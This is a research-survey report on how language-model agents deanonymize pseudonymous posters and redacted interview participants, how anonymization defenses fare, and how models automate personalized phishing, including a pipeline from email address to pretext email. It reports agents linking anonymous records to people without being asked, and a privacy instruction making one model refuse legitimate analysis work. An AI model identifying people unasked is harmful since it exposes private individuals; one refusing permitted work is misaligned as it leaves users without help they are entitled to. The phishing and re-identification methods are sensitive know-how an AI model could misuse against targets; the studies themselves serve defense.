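Researchers ran the agent on 338 Hacker News users whose identities they knew, after removing direct identifiers. It named 226 correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90 percent, and gave no answer for most of the others. It identified a smaller share of people in two smaller Reddit groups. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly, and nine of 36 people asking for career advice correctly and one wrongly. Many of the career posts discussed software work in general terms, without naming an employer or a project.

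Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process. An attacker would spend about $1.50 to $6 for each correct name in the Hacker News group and $4 to $16 in the career group, including the cost of failed attempts. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they did not time one.

Nobody has measured how often a stalker would succeed by searching a forum for "Leeds" and "pumping station" himself, so it is hard to judge how much the agent would help a single determined person. Someone who wanted names for a thousand accounts would pay a few thousand dollars to run the agent.

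### When most people have no match

In the main Hacker News test, all 987 people had an account in the pool. A real attacker rarely knows whether a target does. The stalker can't be sure that Tipton uses the forum, and a company may check its whole staff against a forum of anonymous complaints where only a few of them post.

Let π be the share of the people searched for who really have an account in the pool, r the recall, and f the rate at which the method names an account for someone who has none. Leaving aside wrong guesses about people who do have one:

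precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose r is 0.45, as on Hacker News, and f is 0.005, or one false match for every 200 people without an account. This value of f is only an illustration, because everyone in the Hacker News test had an account, so the test could not measure f. If an attacker searches for 10,000 people and half of them have accounts, the method makes 2,250 correct matches and 25 false ones, so its precision is 99 percent. If only one in 100 has an account, the same method makes 45 correct matches and about 50 false ones, so its precision drops to 48 percent.

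Lermen and colleagues did their own version of this calculation with the divided Reddit histories, using 5,000 accounts that had a match and 5,000 that did not. Their formula adds the term left out above. If m is the share of people with an account for whom the method names the wrong one, then:

precision = πr ÷ (πr + πm + (1 − π)f)

When matches are rare, the term with m shrinks along with the number of correct answers, so the outcome depends on f. The researchers report that their method can still find at least 9 percent of the matchable accounts at 90 percent precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match. They call the trend surprising and conclude that the attack works even when almost nobody is identifiable.

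The sample is too small to support a claim about one in 10,000. With r = 0.09 and π = 0.0001, a precision of 90 percent requires f to be no more than about one in a million, and 5,000 unmatched accounts are too few to measure a rate that low. The strictest threshold probably produced no false matches among the 5,000, which makes the estimate of f zero. π then cancels out of the formula, which would explain why recall levels off at 9 percent instead of continuing to drop.

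But a false-match rate as high as six in 10,000, the usual 95 percent upper limit, could also produce no false matches in 5,000 tries. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5 percent, with some 67 wrong names for each right one. On the same assumptions, the experiment firmly supports 90 percent precision only where at least about one account in 18 has a match. The method may still work well when matches are rarer, but testing that would require a much larger set of unmatched accounts.

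Low precision gives little protection against an attacker who can check the results. A stalker who gets two candidate accounts can read both and recognise Tipton from what he already knows about her. A fraudster can write to both and lose almost nothing if one belongs to the wrong person.

### People who were not hiding

All of the Hacker News test subjects had linked their accounts to their real names. People who do this may mention their employer or home town freely, and removing the link afterwards does not make their posts resemble those of someone hiding their identity. Readers raised this objection when Lermen and colleagues posted a summary of the work, and one answered that the researchers' experiment on redacted interview transcripts comes closest to a fair test.

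Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured may be too high for the average account, and say that the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. But they argue that a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an ordinary profile than about a test profile, so the names the method does give should remain reliable.

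Precision could be lower for careful people even if the rate of wrong guesses stayed the same. If they were ten times harder to find, the 445 correct answers would become about 44, the four errors would remain, and precision would fall from 99 to 92 percent. The rate of wrong guesses might also change. The web agent gave a wrong name for 7 percent of the Hacker News users, 20 percent of the academics and 3 percent of the career posters. This is weak evidence that the rate varies between groups, because the Reddit groups are tiny and the agent had no adjustable threshold.

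The divided Reddit accounts partly answer the objection, since their owners were ordinary users who had not linked themselves to anything. But two halves of one account share a voice and a set of interests, whereas someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness or a bad employer may deliberately keep the subjects apart. The test also required at least three years of activity and 100 comments on each side of the gap. Its high recall therefore applies to long-lived, active accounts, and is little evidence of how well the method would match an account opened for a single confession and then abandoned.

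### Recognition without a search

Another reason to doubt these results is that the models may have memorised content from Reddit and Hacker News during training. Lermen and colleagues reply that the models do better with more reasoning effort, which memorisation alone would not explain, and that memorisation would not make an account's owner any safer.

By late 2026, models could identify some writers from memory alone. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it, without web access, a list of candidates or samples for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It also identified who wrote 55 percent of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been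 public.

A person who opens a throwaway account for one sensitive post may also have a main account with years of history. A language model that recognises the writing can link the two, and the attacker can then use details in the main account to identify the person.

How many people this affects is disputed. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished drafts, including text from her school days and text in genres she had never published in. Mills replies in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that such demonstrations come from well-known writers, and Piper acknowledges that the model can't name just anyone from one passage.

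An author doesn't have to be famous for a model to recognise their writing. Iyyer's Reddit users were not celebrities, but they were extremely prolific, and accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing the model had seen in training. A model's answer when asked how familiar it was with someone predicted whether it could recognise that person's work. Tipton, who posts a few times a month, may have written too little for a model to know her style, but a matcher could still find the details about the pumping stations, the twins and the marathons.

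## Identifying people in anonymized text

Researchers and companies often publish what people tell them after removing the names. Suppose Joan Tipton gives an interview about how she uses AI at a water company. The publisher deletes her name, employer and city but keeps a passage about pump-scheduling software that she once presented at a conference. Anyone trying to identify her has one text, no list of candidates, and the whole web to search.

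In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) released 1,250 interviews of this kind. It had used its model Claude to interview 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 people from creative occupations and 125 scientists about their use of AI, for 10 to 15 minutes each. All of them had agreed to have their transcripts published, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before releasing them.

### Attempts to name the participants

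Scientists are the easiest to trace, because a description of a project may match a published paper. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out the 24 scientists whose interviews mentioned a publication, then had an agent search the web for each one. The agent matched seven interviews to papers at its highest confidence level. Li checked these matches by hand and accepted six, rejecting the seventh because the project still seemed to be unpublished. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Ordinary chatbots with web search did similarly well, so a novice would not have to build a tool.

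Six is a quarter of the 24 interviews Li tried, but less than 5 percent of the scientists. Finding the paper also doesn't always identify the speaker. A thesis has one author, but a paper by five people leaves five candidates unless the interview shows who did what.

Lermen and colleagues ran their web agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers accepted nine of the names (82 percent precision) and rejected two because the transcript contradicted something in the person's academic profile. Ko and colleagues used another agent to identify six scientists. It is not known how many of them were also among Li's six, because both teams withheld the names.

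In *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Jianing Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. Their agent named an individual for 72 of them. Because a web search can return different pages each time, they ran the agent up to four times on each interview and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs. Forty-two matches passed, and a second search method added one more, for a total of 43, or 3.4 percent of the interviews.

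None of these counts is certain, because the released data contain no names to check against. Even when a paper fits an interview, a colleague on the same project might fit nearly as well. Repeated runs show only that an agent is consistent, and the same web page could mislead it every time. The researchers also cannot say how many participants a better search would have found.

Ko and colleagues knew the correct answer in one case. They took 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group of at most 12 people, masked the direct identifiers, and gave the conversations to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one member of the group from mentions of a research topic, a role, a rough location and some dated events.

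The interviews contain things that scientists might not want under their names, such as criticism of colleagues, doubts about their own skills, and uses of AI that may break a journal's rules. Li reported her findings to Anthropic a day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Li points out that the script for the general workforce included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". She adds in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) that an interviewer's follow-up questions draw out details gradually, so people may not notice how much they have revealed. Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses from interviews since late March 2026, depending on each participant's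 choices.

### Synthetic interviews with known answers

To measure accuracy, Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews about real people. They chose users of a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and invite questions, taking only those who had given their identity and linked to web pages about themselves. A model collected facts from those pages, then wrote an eight-question interview in which the person discusses using AI at work and hints at employers and publications without naming them. Reviewers removed any remaining direct identifiers. The interviews included about half of the collected facts. Thirty people who tried to tell them from Anthropic's real interviews were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than chance.

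Wen and Li tested nine models in 15 configurations, some with different levels of reasoning effort and some without web search. The five best configurations each identified between 47.0 and 48.3 percent of the interviewees. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

These scores are generous because models could list several candidates, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right. In the six strongest configurations, only 18 to 45 percent of all the names listed were right. When Wen and Li kept only the names that a model had marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97 percent were right, but Kimi K3, for example, then had an answer for only 39 percent of the interviews. The scoring program also allowed for misspellings so loosely that it would accept "Michael Green" for "Michael Brown", so it may have counted a few wrong answers as correct.

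The gap between 48 percent here and 3.4 percent for the real interviews comes largely from who the people are. Anthropic recruited its participants through crowdwork platforms, and many of them probably have little about their work online. The synthetic interviewees are mostly journalists, filmmakers, company founders and professors, and a model wrote each interview from facts on pages that a search might find. Among the synthetic interviewees, the configurations identified an average of 51 percent of the professors and 6 percent of the actors, counting only high-confidence answers. A professor's university, research field and publications together point to one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

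### Search, memory and reasoning effort

An agent can identify an interviewee by finding a page about them, or by recognising them from its training and searching only for confirmation. To distinguish between these, Wen and Li reran four models without web access. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified between 15 and 28 percent of the interviewees. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and cheaper model, identified 2.8 percent.

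The search logs support the same division. If an agent searches for a name before the name has appeared in any result, the name did not come from the search. Kimi K3 did this with the correct name in 22.4 percent of the interviews. In another 19.1 percent, it used the correct name only after it had appeared in a result. Without web access, Kimi K3 still identified 81 percent of the people in the first group but only 25 percent of those in the second. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort depended much more on search.

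Kimi K3 could therefore still make about half of its correct identifications if web pages were taken down. Iyyer points out that nobody can delete a person's writing from a model that has already learned from it. Some models, though, are less reliable when they rely on memory alone. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash marked a name as very high confidence, it was right 99 percent of the time with search and 55 percent without.

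Agents that do search have the most trouble finding the right page. Once the interviewee's name appeared in a search result, the models identified the interviewee correctly 91 percent of the time, but even the best configuration's searches returned the name for only 53 percent of the interviews.

Greater reasoning effort helps mainly by making a model's searches more likely to turn up the right name. GPT-5 Mini identified 24.8 percent of the interviewees at minimal effort and 38.7 percent at high effort, while the share of interviews for which its searches turned up the right name rose from 26.6 to 43.1 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra identified 38.9 percent with reasoning switched off and 48.1 percent at its highest setting, and the share for which it found the right name rose similarly. GPT-5 Mini almost never searched for the interviewee by name at minimal effort, but did so for a third of the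 interviews at high effort.

To achieve this improvement, GPT-5 Mini took in about 17 times as much text per interview at high effort as at minimal effort. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model, was as accurate without reasoning as GPT-5 Mini was at high effort, and took 13 seconds per interview instead of 127.

### Defenses on a sample of 143 interviews

Wen and Li then tested ways of protecting the interviewees. They chose 143 interviews that at least one of the 12 configurations in this part of the study had solved, including some that all 12 had solved. Average accuracy without any defense was 75.1 percent, far above the rate for the full set, because the sample leaves out everyone whom no model could identify.

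| Defense | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Most successful configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Targeted redaction | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Privacy instruction | – | 21.6% | 58.0% |

Organisations that release text usually mask it first, using a program that finds and blanks out names, places and similar items. Masking helps little here because ordinary phrases identify the person, such as mentions of a job, a project and the years spent on it. "The software I presented for scheduling pumps", for example, contains no name to mask. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *RAT-Bench* that masking is unreliable even for plainer facts. They ran 12 anonymization tools on invented texts about people drawn from US census data.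 They counted a person as re-identified if a model could recover a direct identifier, or enough other facts that fewer than five Americans would be likely to share them. The average re-identification risk was 44 percent when the facts were given in a standard form and 69 percent when they were worded unusually.

Paraphrasing the masked text removes distinctive wording but keeps the biographical details. It lowered mean accuracy to 45.9 percent, though several models still identified about two-thirds of the people. Iyyer likewise found that AI paraphrasing only partly protects authors whom models recognise by their writing.

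To add false details, a model replaced true facts with plausible invented ones of the same type. This cut mean accuracy to 34.2 percent, and no configuration identified the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. The test favored the defender, who had the list of facts behind each interview, whereas a real publisher would have to work them out. Some models detected that the false facts contradicted the rest of the text, treated them as transcription errors and kept the right candidate. An interview containing invented facts is also of doubtful use to a researcher.

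Targeted redaction did about as well without adding anything untrue. Wen and Li used a model to identify, from the attacking agents' searches, the phrases that had led the agents to each person. They then trained a small open-weight model to find such phrases in interviews it had not seen, and deleted what it marked. The agents' mean accuracy fell to 35.1 percent. Accuracy was 48.4 percent when they paraphrased the marked phrases instead.

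The privacy instruction, which told the model not to identify anyone, had the lowest average identification rate, but its results varied the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort named nobody correctly. GPT-5 Mini at minimal effort still identified 58.0 percent of people, and Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it. A publisher cannot attach such an instruction to a transcript. The person running the model has to include it, and someone with an open-weight model can leave it out.

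### Withheld names and wrong names

With the privacy instruction, the models declined to name anyone in 989 of 1,716 runs, but in 37 percent of those 989 runs the correct name had already appeared in their search results. An agent writes its queries from details in the interview, and the search engine returns matching pages, including any names on them, so the agent can retrieve a name before it decides whether to state it. The instruction reduced the share of runs in which the interviewee's name appeared in the search results from 76.6 percent to 43.8 percent, but it had more effect on the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name, yet it retrieved one for 62 percent of the interviews.

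When a model withholds a name, anyone who can read the agent's search log can find it there. In 58 percent of the runs where the models withheld a name, they still described the person, sometimes including their research field and institutions. A short search on those details could reveal the name without the log.

False details can also lead an agent to the wrong person. If Tipton's publisher changes her pumps to turbines, an agent may settle on a real turbine engineer, who then gets blamed for what Tipton said about her managers. Models made such errors even with unaltered interviews. When the right name was in the search results and a model chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82 percent of the time. Wen and Li argue that tests of a defense should count these misidentifications as well as the correct ones, since sending an attacker after a stranger only shifts the harm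 to that stranger.

A model may also wrongly name someone close to the author. Kelsey Piper, writing for The Argument, gave Claude Opus 4.7 private messages by a friend who has published little, and it attributed them to two other members of the same chat group, one of them Piper. Wen and Li's agent named an individual for 72 real interviews, and 30 of those names failed the check by repeated runs. Some of the 30 may have been right, but an attacker who ran the agent only once could not have told which.

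### Anonymizing against a simulated attacker

Targeted redaction starts from the clues that attackers use. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used this idea in a method called adversarial anonymization. One model tries to infer facts such as age and location from a text and explains which words revealed them. A second model rewrites those words. The two steps repeat until the first model can infer nothing more or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

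The researchers tested this on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier work on attribute inference. GPT-4 inferred 86.7 percent of the labelled facts from the original comments and 66.3 percent after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked them. After five rounds of adversarial anonymization, it inferred 41.6 percent. Precise facts were easier to remove than general ones. Three rounds cut GPT-4's accuracy to 1.3 percent on cities but only to 46.1 percent on countries, though knowing someone's country does little to identify them. Fifty volunteers found the rewritten texts far more readable than the masked ones. Each round cost less than four cents per comment.

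This experiment measured whether the attacking model could infer facts about people, not whether it could recover their names, and the model had no web search. It also used a fixed list of eight attributes, which does not cover a pump-scheduling project. Krčo and colleagues found that the method reduces risk drastically when it is given the exact list of relevant attributes, but is less effective with a generic list.

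Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, addressed both weaknesses with a method called AURA. A model with web search first lists whatever might identify the particular speaker and adds it to the eight attributes. AURA then rewrites only the phrases it judges risky. The researchers tested it on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent had linked to one person or a small group, a looser criterion than the one used for the 43 matches.

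| Method | Interviews identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 | 96% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, eight attributes | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA, tailored list | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The ranges in the middle column cover three attacking models and, for AURA, different rewriting models. "Information kept" is the share of links between speakers' backgrounds and what they said that a model could still recover from the text. The tailored list accounts for most of the added protection. The researchers also tried differential privacy, which randomly changes a text to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy. At its strictest setting, it prevented every identification but preserved none of the information.

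Neither AURA nor Staab and colleagues' method offers such a guarantee. Both are only as good as the attacker they simulate, and a publisher cannot take back a transcript when a better model comes out. This also matters legally. According to Krčo and colleagues, EU law treats data as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly, and the UK regulator now asks publishers to consider what language models could do.

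### Identification that nobody requested

In the cases described so far, someone was trying to identify the speaker. Ko and colleagues tested whether agents also identify people during ordinary work. They built pairs of tables with ten records each, one anonymous and one with customer numbers or similar identifiers. Exactly one person appeared in both. In one version, the user asks a business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews spend more. In the others, the user asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables, or to find a particular customer in the anonymous table.

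| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The percentages show how often the agent linked the right records. Claude 4.5 did so in about three-quarters of the cases where nobody had asked it to, so an analyst could learn who wrote an anonymous review without intending to.

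The test's design encouraged this. The researchers discarded any task that an agent could complete with one table, which gave the agent a reason to join the two. With only ten records, people were also unlikely to resemble each other. The rates in ordinary office work could be much lower.

A privacy instruction reduced unrequested identification to 7 percent or less for all three models, but it also lowered their completion of the business tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points. When the user asked the model to identify a particular customer, the instruction cut Claude 4.5's identification rate from 98 to 3 percent, but its task completion rate also fell from 99 to 45 percent because it refused legitimate parts of the work. Adversarial anonymization would not depend on the instruction, because it removes the clues before any agent reads them. However, the clues in these tables were details that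 an analyst may need, such as how often a customer asked for refunds.

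## Personalized phishing emails

An attacker can use a profile to choose the subject of a phishing email. Anyone who knows that Joan Tipton once presented pump-scheduling software can email her an invitation to speak at a fake conference, with a link to the programme. The linked page may ask for her work password or install malware.

In most phishing, criminals send the same deceptive message to thousands of people and hope that a few respond. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to its recipient, gets more responses, but somebody used to have to research each recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up only 0.1 percent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 percent of data breaches. If a model can do the research and the writing for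 a few cents, criminals can send tailored messages to many people.

Researchers usually measure success by the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in a test email. In both of the main field experiments, emails personalized by models did better than generic ones, but the results differed on whether a model does as well as a skilled human writer.

### From an email address to a message

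Czybik and colleagues automated the whole process, starting with only a work email address. Without using a language model, a program enters the address in a search engine and downloads the first five pages. A small language model then reads each page and keeps only the information about the owner of the address, and another model merges the extracts into a profile.

Next, a model reads the profile and searches a list of invented people, such as conference organisers and training providers, for a sender who might interest the recipient. Finally, a model writes the email around a pretext, a made-up story that gives the recipient a reason to act. For university staff, the models mostly chose conference invitations, requests to collaborate and administrative notices. People chose the target organisation, invented the senders and set up the mail server beforehand.

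The model therefore replaces human reading and writing, while ordinary software does the searching and sending. The reading takes a person longer than the writing. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did the same work by hand for four targets, spending an average of 23 minutes researching each person and 10 minutes writing the email.

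A personalized phishing email needs very few details from the target's profile. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five models write nearly 18,000 emails based on public Instagram posts by 200 people. The researchers did not send any of the emails. Posts beyond the first ten or so added little new information. The emails mentioned between 17 and 50 people, places, organisations and other entities, but only one or two details, such as a hobby or a recent trip, came from the person's own posts. The models made up most of the rest. A wrong fact in the profile therefore does not weaken the attack unless the model uses it.

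### Trials before 2025

Automatic personalization is older than large language models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a tool by Seymour and Tully that selected likely victims and wrote messages about topics from their social media timelines. Between 30 and 66 percent of recipients clicked, nearly three times the rate for traditional attacks. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite another early experiment in which using a person's social contacts raised the success rate from 16 to 72 percent. Personalization was already effective, so language models mostly help by making it possible for almost any target without a human researcher.

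In two tests in 2023, phishing emails written by people still got more clicks than those written by language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* describes a trial with 112 people in which 37 percent clicked emails written by GPT-4 and 74 percent clicked emails written by people using a method based on the psychology of deception. Emails that combined GPT-4 with this method got 62 percent. SecurityWeek reports that in an IBM test the same year, the human-written email had a click rate of 14 percent and the model's had 11 percent.

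Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has compared phishing by AI and by human specialists over time. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* gives 2023 success rates of 4.2 percent for the humans and 2.9 percent for AI, so the AI did 31 percent worse. By March 2025 the AI did 24 percent better than the humans. SecurityWeek's article calls this a 55 percent improvement, which is the sum of 31 and 24. Relative to the human rate, the AI's rate rose from 0.69 to 1.24, an increase of about 80 percent.

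Not all of that rise is due to better models. Hoxhunt used a single prompt in 2023 but later built agents that it kept refining. The company also has a commercial interest in alarming results. Still, the upward trend is plausible. The best human emails had a click rate of 74 percent in one trial and 4.2 percent in another, so a click rate means little without the audience and setting.

### Heiding and colleagues' 101 volunteers

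The most widely quoted numbers come from Heiding and colleagues, who first released them in 2024. They recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their affiliation and main field, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups.

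One group received a generic email, adapted from real spam, that advertised a research workshop. For a second group, the researchers used their expertise in phishing to write the email. For the other two groups, an agent running on GPT-4o researched each person and built a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email; both were leading models in 2024. For one of these two groups, the researchers could correct the profile or the text before the email went out.

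| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Written by experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The paper reports click rates to one decimal place, and for groups of about 25, only these counts match those rates. The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

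The trial is good evidence that tailored emails get more clicks than the generic one it used. The click rate was 42 percentage points higher in the fully automated group than in the generic group, with an interval of about 17 to 61. The trial is much weaker evidence that the model equals an expert, because with so few people, the model's true click rate could be about 26 points above or below the experts'. The trial also can't show whether human help is worth the effort. The researchers edited the text of 48 percent of the emails in the human-assisted group, mostly by changing a few words, and that group produced 14 clicks, the same number as the fully automated group.

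The expert benchmark also has problems. The experts wrote one email for the whole group, an invitation to join a cross-disciplinary research project that suited almost any student or academic, while the model wrote a different email for each person. The trial therefore did not test how well the experts could have done with half an hour per target.

A formatting mistake also affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, making the link extend over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The difference could be due to chance. If the mistake did increase clicks, the experts' click rate without it would be closer to 38 percent than 54 percent, and the model's emails did better than theirs.

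Other reports give the same two rates without these caveats. A Microsoft threat summary presents them as a general statistic, with 54 percent for AI-automated phishing against 12 percent for standard attempts, a 4.5-fold increase. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeats them, along with a fiftyfold gain in profit that also matches Heiding and colleagues' estimate. If the rates come from this trial, they are based on 14 clicks in one group and three in the other, and the ratio between them could be anything from 1.5 to 14.

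### Czybik and colleagues' 7,741 employees

Czybik and colleagues worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly tests its staff with simulated phishing emails. They found public information linked to the work addresses of 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees. Of these, 3,310 received emails personalized by models, 100 received emails personalized by a person, and 600 received generic emails for comparison. The 3,731 employees with no such information also received generic emails.

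A person wrote one of the two generic emails, a password-reset message for the university's file-sharing service. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a survey on internal communication. For each human-personalized email, a senior researcher with experience of phishing spent five minutes reading up to five web pages about the target and two minutes writing.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
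|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's headline click rate for the model-personalized emails is 10.0 percent, which is 330 clicks divided by all 3,310 emails sent. For the other groups, the paper divides by emails delivered, which would make this rate 10.4 percent.

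Its other headline result is that personalization multiplies the click rate by 2.74. That figure compares all personalized emails (354 clicks from 3,276) with all generic ones (144 from 3,653), including 24 clicks on the human writer's emails. The ratio for the models alone is 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, published by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, gives 2.4, which matches the ratio of 10.0 percent to the 4.1 percent for the human-written generic email.

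All three ratios are probably too high, because most people who received generic emails were employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and those employees clicked less often (3.6 percent). The fair comparison is with the 600 people who had public information online but whom the researchers randomly chose to receive a generic email. Of the 547 whose emails arrived, 32 clicked (5.9 percent). Compared with that group, personalization by models multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.5.

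The measured gain from personalization also depends on which generic email is used as the baseline. In 2024 the university had tested its academic staff with one password-reset email and its other staff with another, and got click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 percent. The gain would have looked smaller with either of those as the baseline. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (Braun, 2025) analysed 96 test campaigns in 36 organizations and concluded that results from one or two organizations do not generalize. That applies to the Braunschweig results too, despite the thousands of recipients.

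### Three cents an email

The emails cost an estimated three cents each, or about $120 for 4,010 emails. Running the models took about 50 hours on one graphics processor, which the researchers priced at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour, and faster access to the search engine cost $20. The paper's introduction gives a different figure, a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people who received the emails, which is four and a half cents each. Either way, the cost is small and close to the four cents per email that Heiding and colleagues paid for commercial models.

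Both figures exclude the work of building the system. In the Braunschweig system, all the models that handled employees' data were open-weight and ran on the researchers' own hardware. Small models often had trouble producing a well-formed email, so the researchers trained the final model on example emails that GPT-4o, a commercial model, had written to fictitious people.

The model's emails cost three cents each and had a click rate of 10.4 percent, so an attacker pays about 29 cents per click. The human specialist spent seven minutes on each email and got a click from roughly one in four, so each click took 29 minutes of work. The model's emails were less than half as effective, but anyone who wants many clicks would still choose the model. This is the throughput uplift that Rodriguez and colleagues describe.

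### Why the two trials disagree about human writers

In Heiding and colleagues' trial the model and the experts tied, but in Braunschweig the human writer got 2.3 times as many clicks as the models. Several differences between the trials explain why click rates were so much lower in Braunschweig. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive emails. The Braunschweig employees had received a notice a week earlier announcing phishing training, with instructions to delete anything suspicious, and some of them may have been on holiday or no longer using the account. These differences don't explain why the models fell behind in Braunschweig. They should not have favoured the human writer much, because the model-written and human-written emails went to the same kind of employee under the same conditions.

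The Braunschweig emails bypassed the university's spam filter by arrangement, while Heiding and colleagues' emails had to get through ordinary commercial filters. Within each trial, the human's emails and the model's again got the same treatment.

Three other differences are directly relevant to the gap. Heiding and colleagues' agent started with each person's affiliation and field. It gathered correct and sufficient information in 88 percent of cases and picked the wrong person in only 4 percent. The Braunschweig models started with only an address and five pages. The human writer had no more than that but read the pages directly, while the model that wrote the emails received only a profile that smaller models had compiled, and details can get lost at each step.

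The models also differed greatly. The Braunschweig models had 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles than the local models.

In Braunschweig, "human-written" meant a message composed for one person, whereas in the trial with volunteers it meant a single message for everyone in the group.

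Whether chance could explain the disagreement depends on how the gap is measured. The Braunschweig gap of 14 percentage points is well within the uncertainty of the smaller trial. The relative gap fits less well, because the volunteers' results make it unlikely that the expert email was more than about 1.7 times as effective as the model's. The human rate in Braunschweig is also uncertain, at 17 to 34 percent, and reflects one person's skill. But even 17 percent is well above the models' 10.4 percent, so the human writer's lead there was real.

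The most likely explanation is that small models in 2025 wrote worse spear phishing emails than an expert who had seven minutes, and that the best models of 2024 wrote emails at least roughly as effective as a good mass email. Neither result is much evidence of what models can do in late 2026. Czybik and colleagues treat their human writer's 24.2 percent as an upper bound for better models, but there is no reason to assume that a model that reads fifty pages about a target can't do better than a person who read five. Open-weight models have also improved, and two of them were among the best at identifying people in Wen and Li's interviews.

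### More information did not mean more clicks

The Braunschweig researchers divided the employees into three groups by the length of the profile the models had written about each one. Those with the longest profiles were the hardest to deceive, although the researchers had expected people with the most public information to be the easiest.

| Length of profile | Personalized by models | Generic emails |
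|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

The last column combines the two generic emails. Personalization appears to have more than doubled the click rate for people with short profiles and barely changed it for people with long ones, but this comparison is based on only 10 to 12 clicks per group.

Czybik and colleagues attribute the lower click rate for long profiles to how the models write. They argue that a model given a short profile builds the email around the few facts it has, whereas a model given a long one paraphrases and drifts from the subject. They measured this by the share of each profile's words that reappeared in the email. The median was 17 percent for long profiles and 18 percent for the others, a difference that seems too small to explain why the click rate halved. Their measure of shared topics was also only slightly lower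 for long profiles.

Another possibility is that people with long profiles are harder to deceive. They clicked the generic emails about as often as everyone else, which is weak evidence against general wariness because there were only ten clicks. They may be wary of these particular pretexts. A professor with a long public record, for example, probably receives real conference invitations every week and knows what they look like. Profile length is also an imperfect measure of how much information is public, since it depends on what the model included.

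In *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues varied how much personal information phishing emails contained. The 180 American workers in the study supplied details of their own jobs, then judged eight emails that GPT-4o had written for them. The least personalized emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague's name and a shared project.

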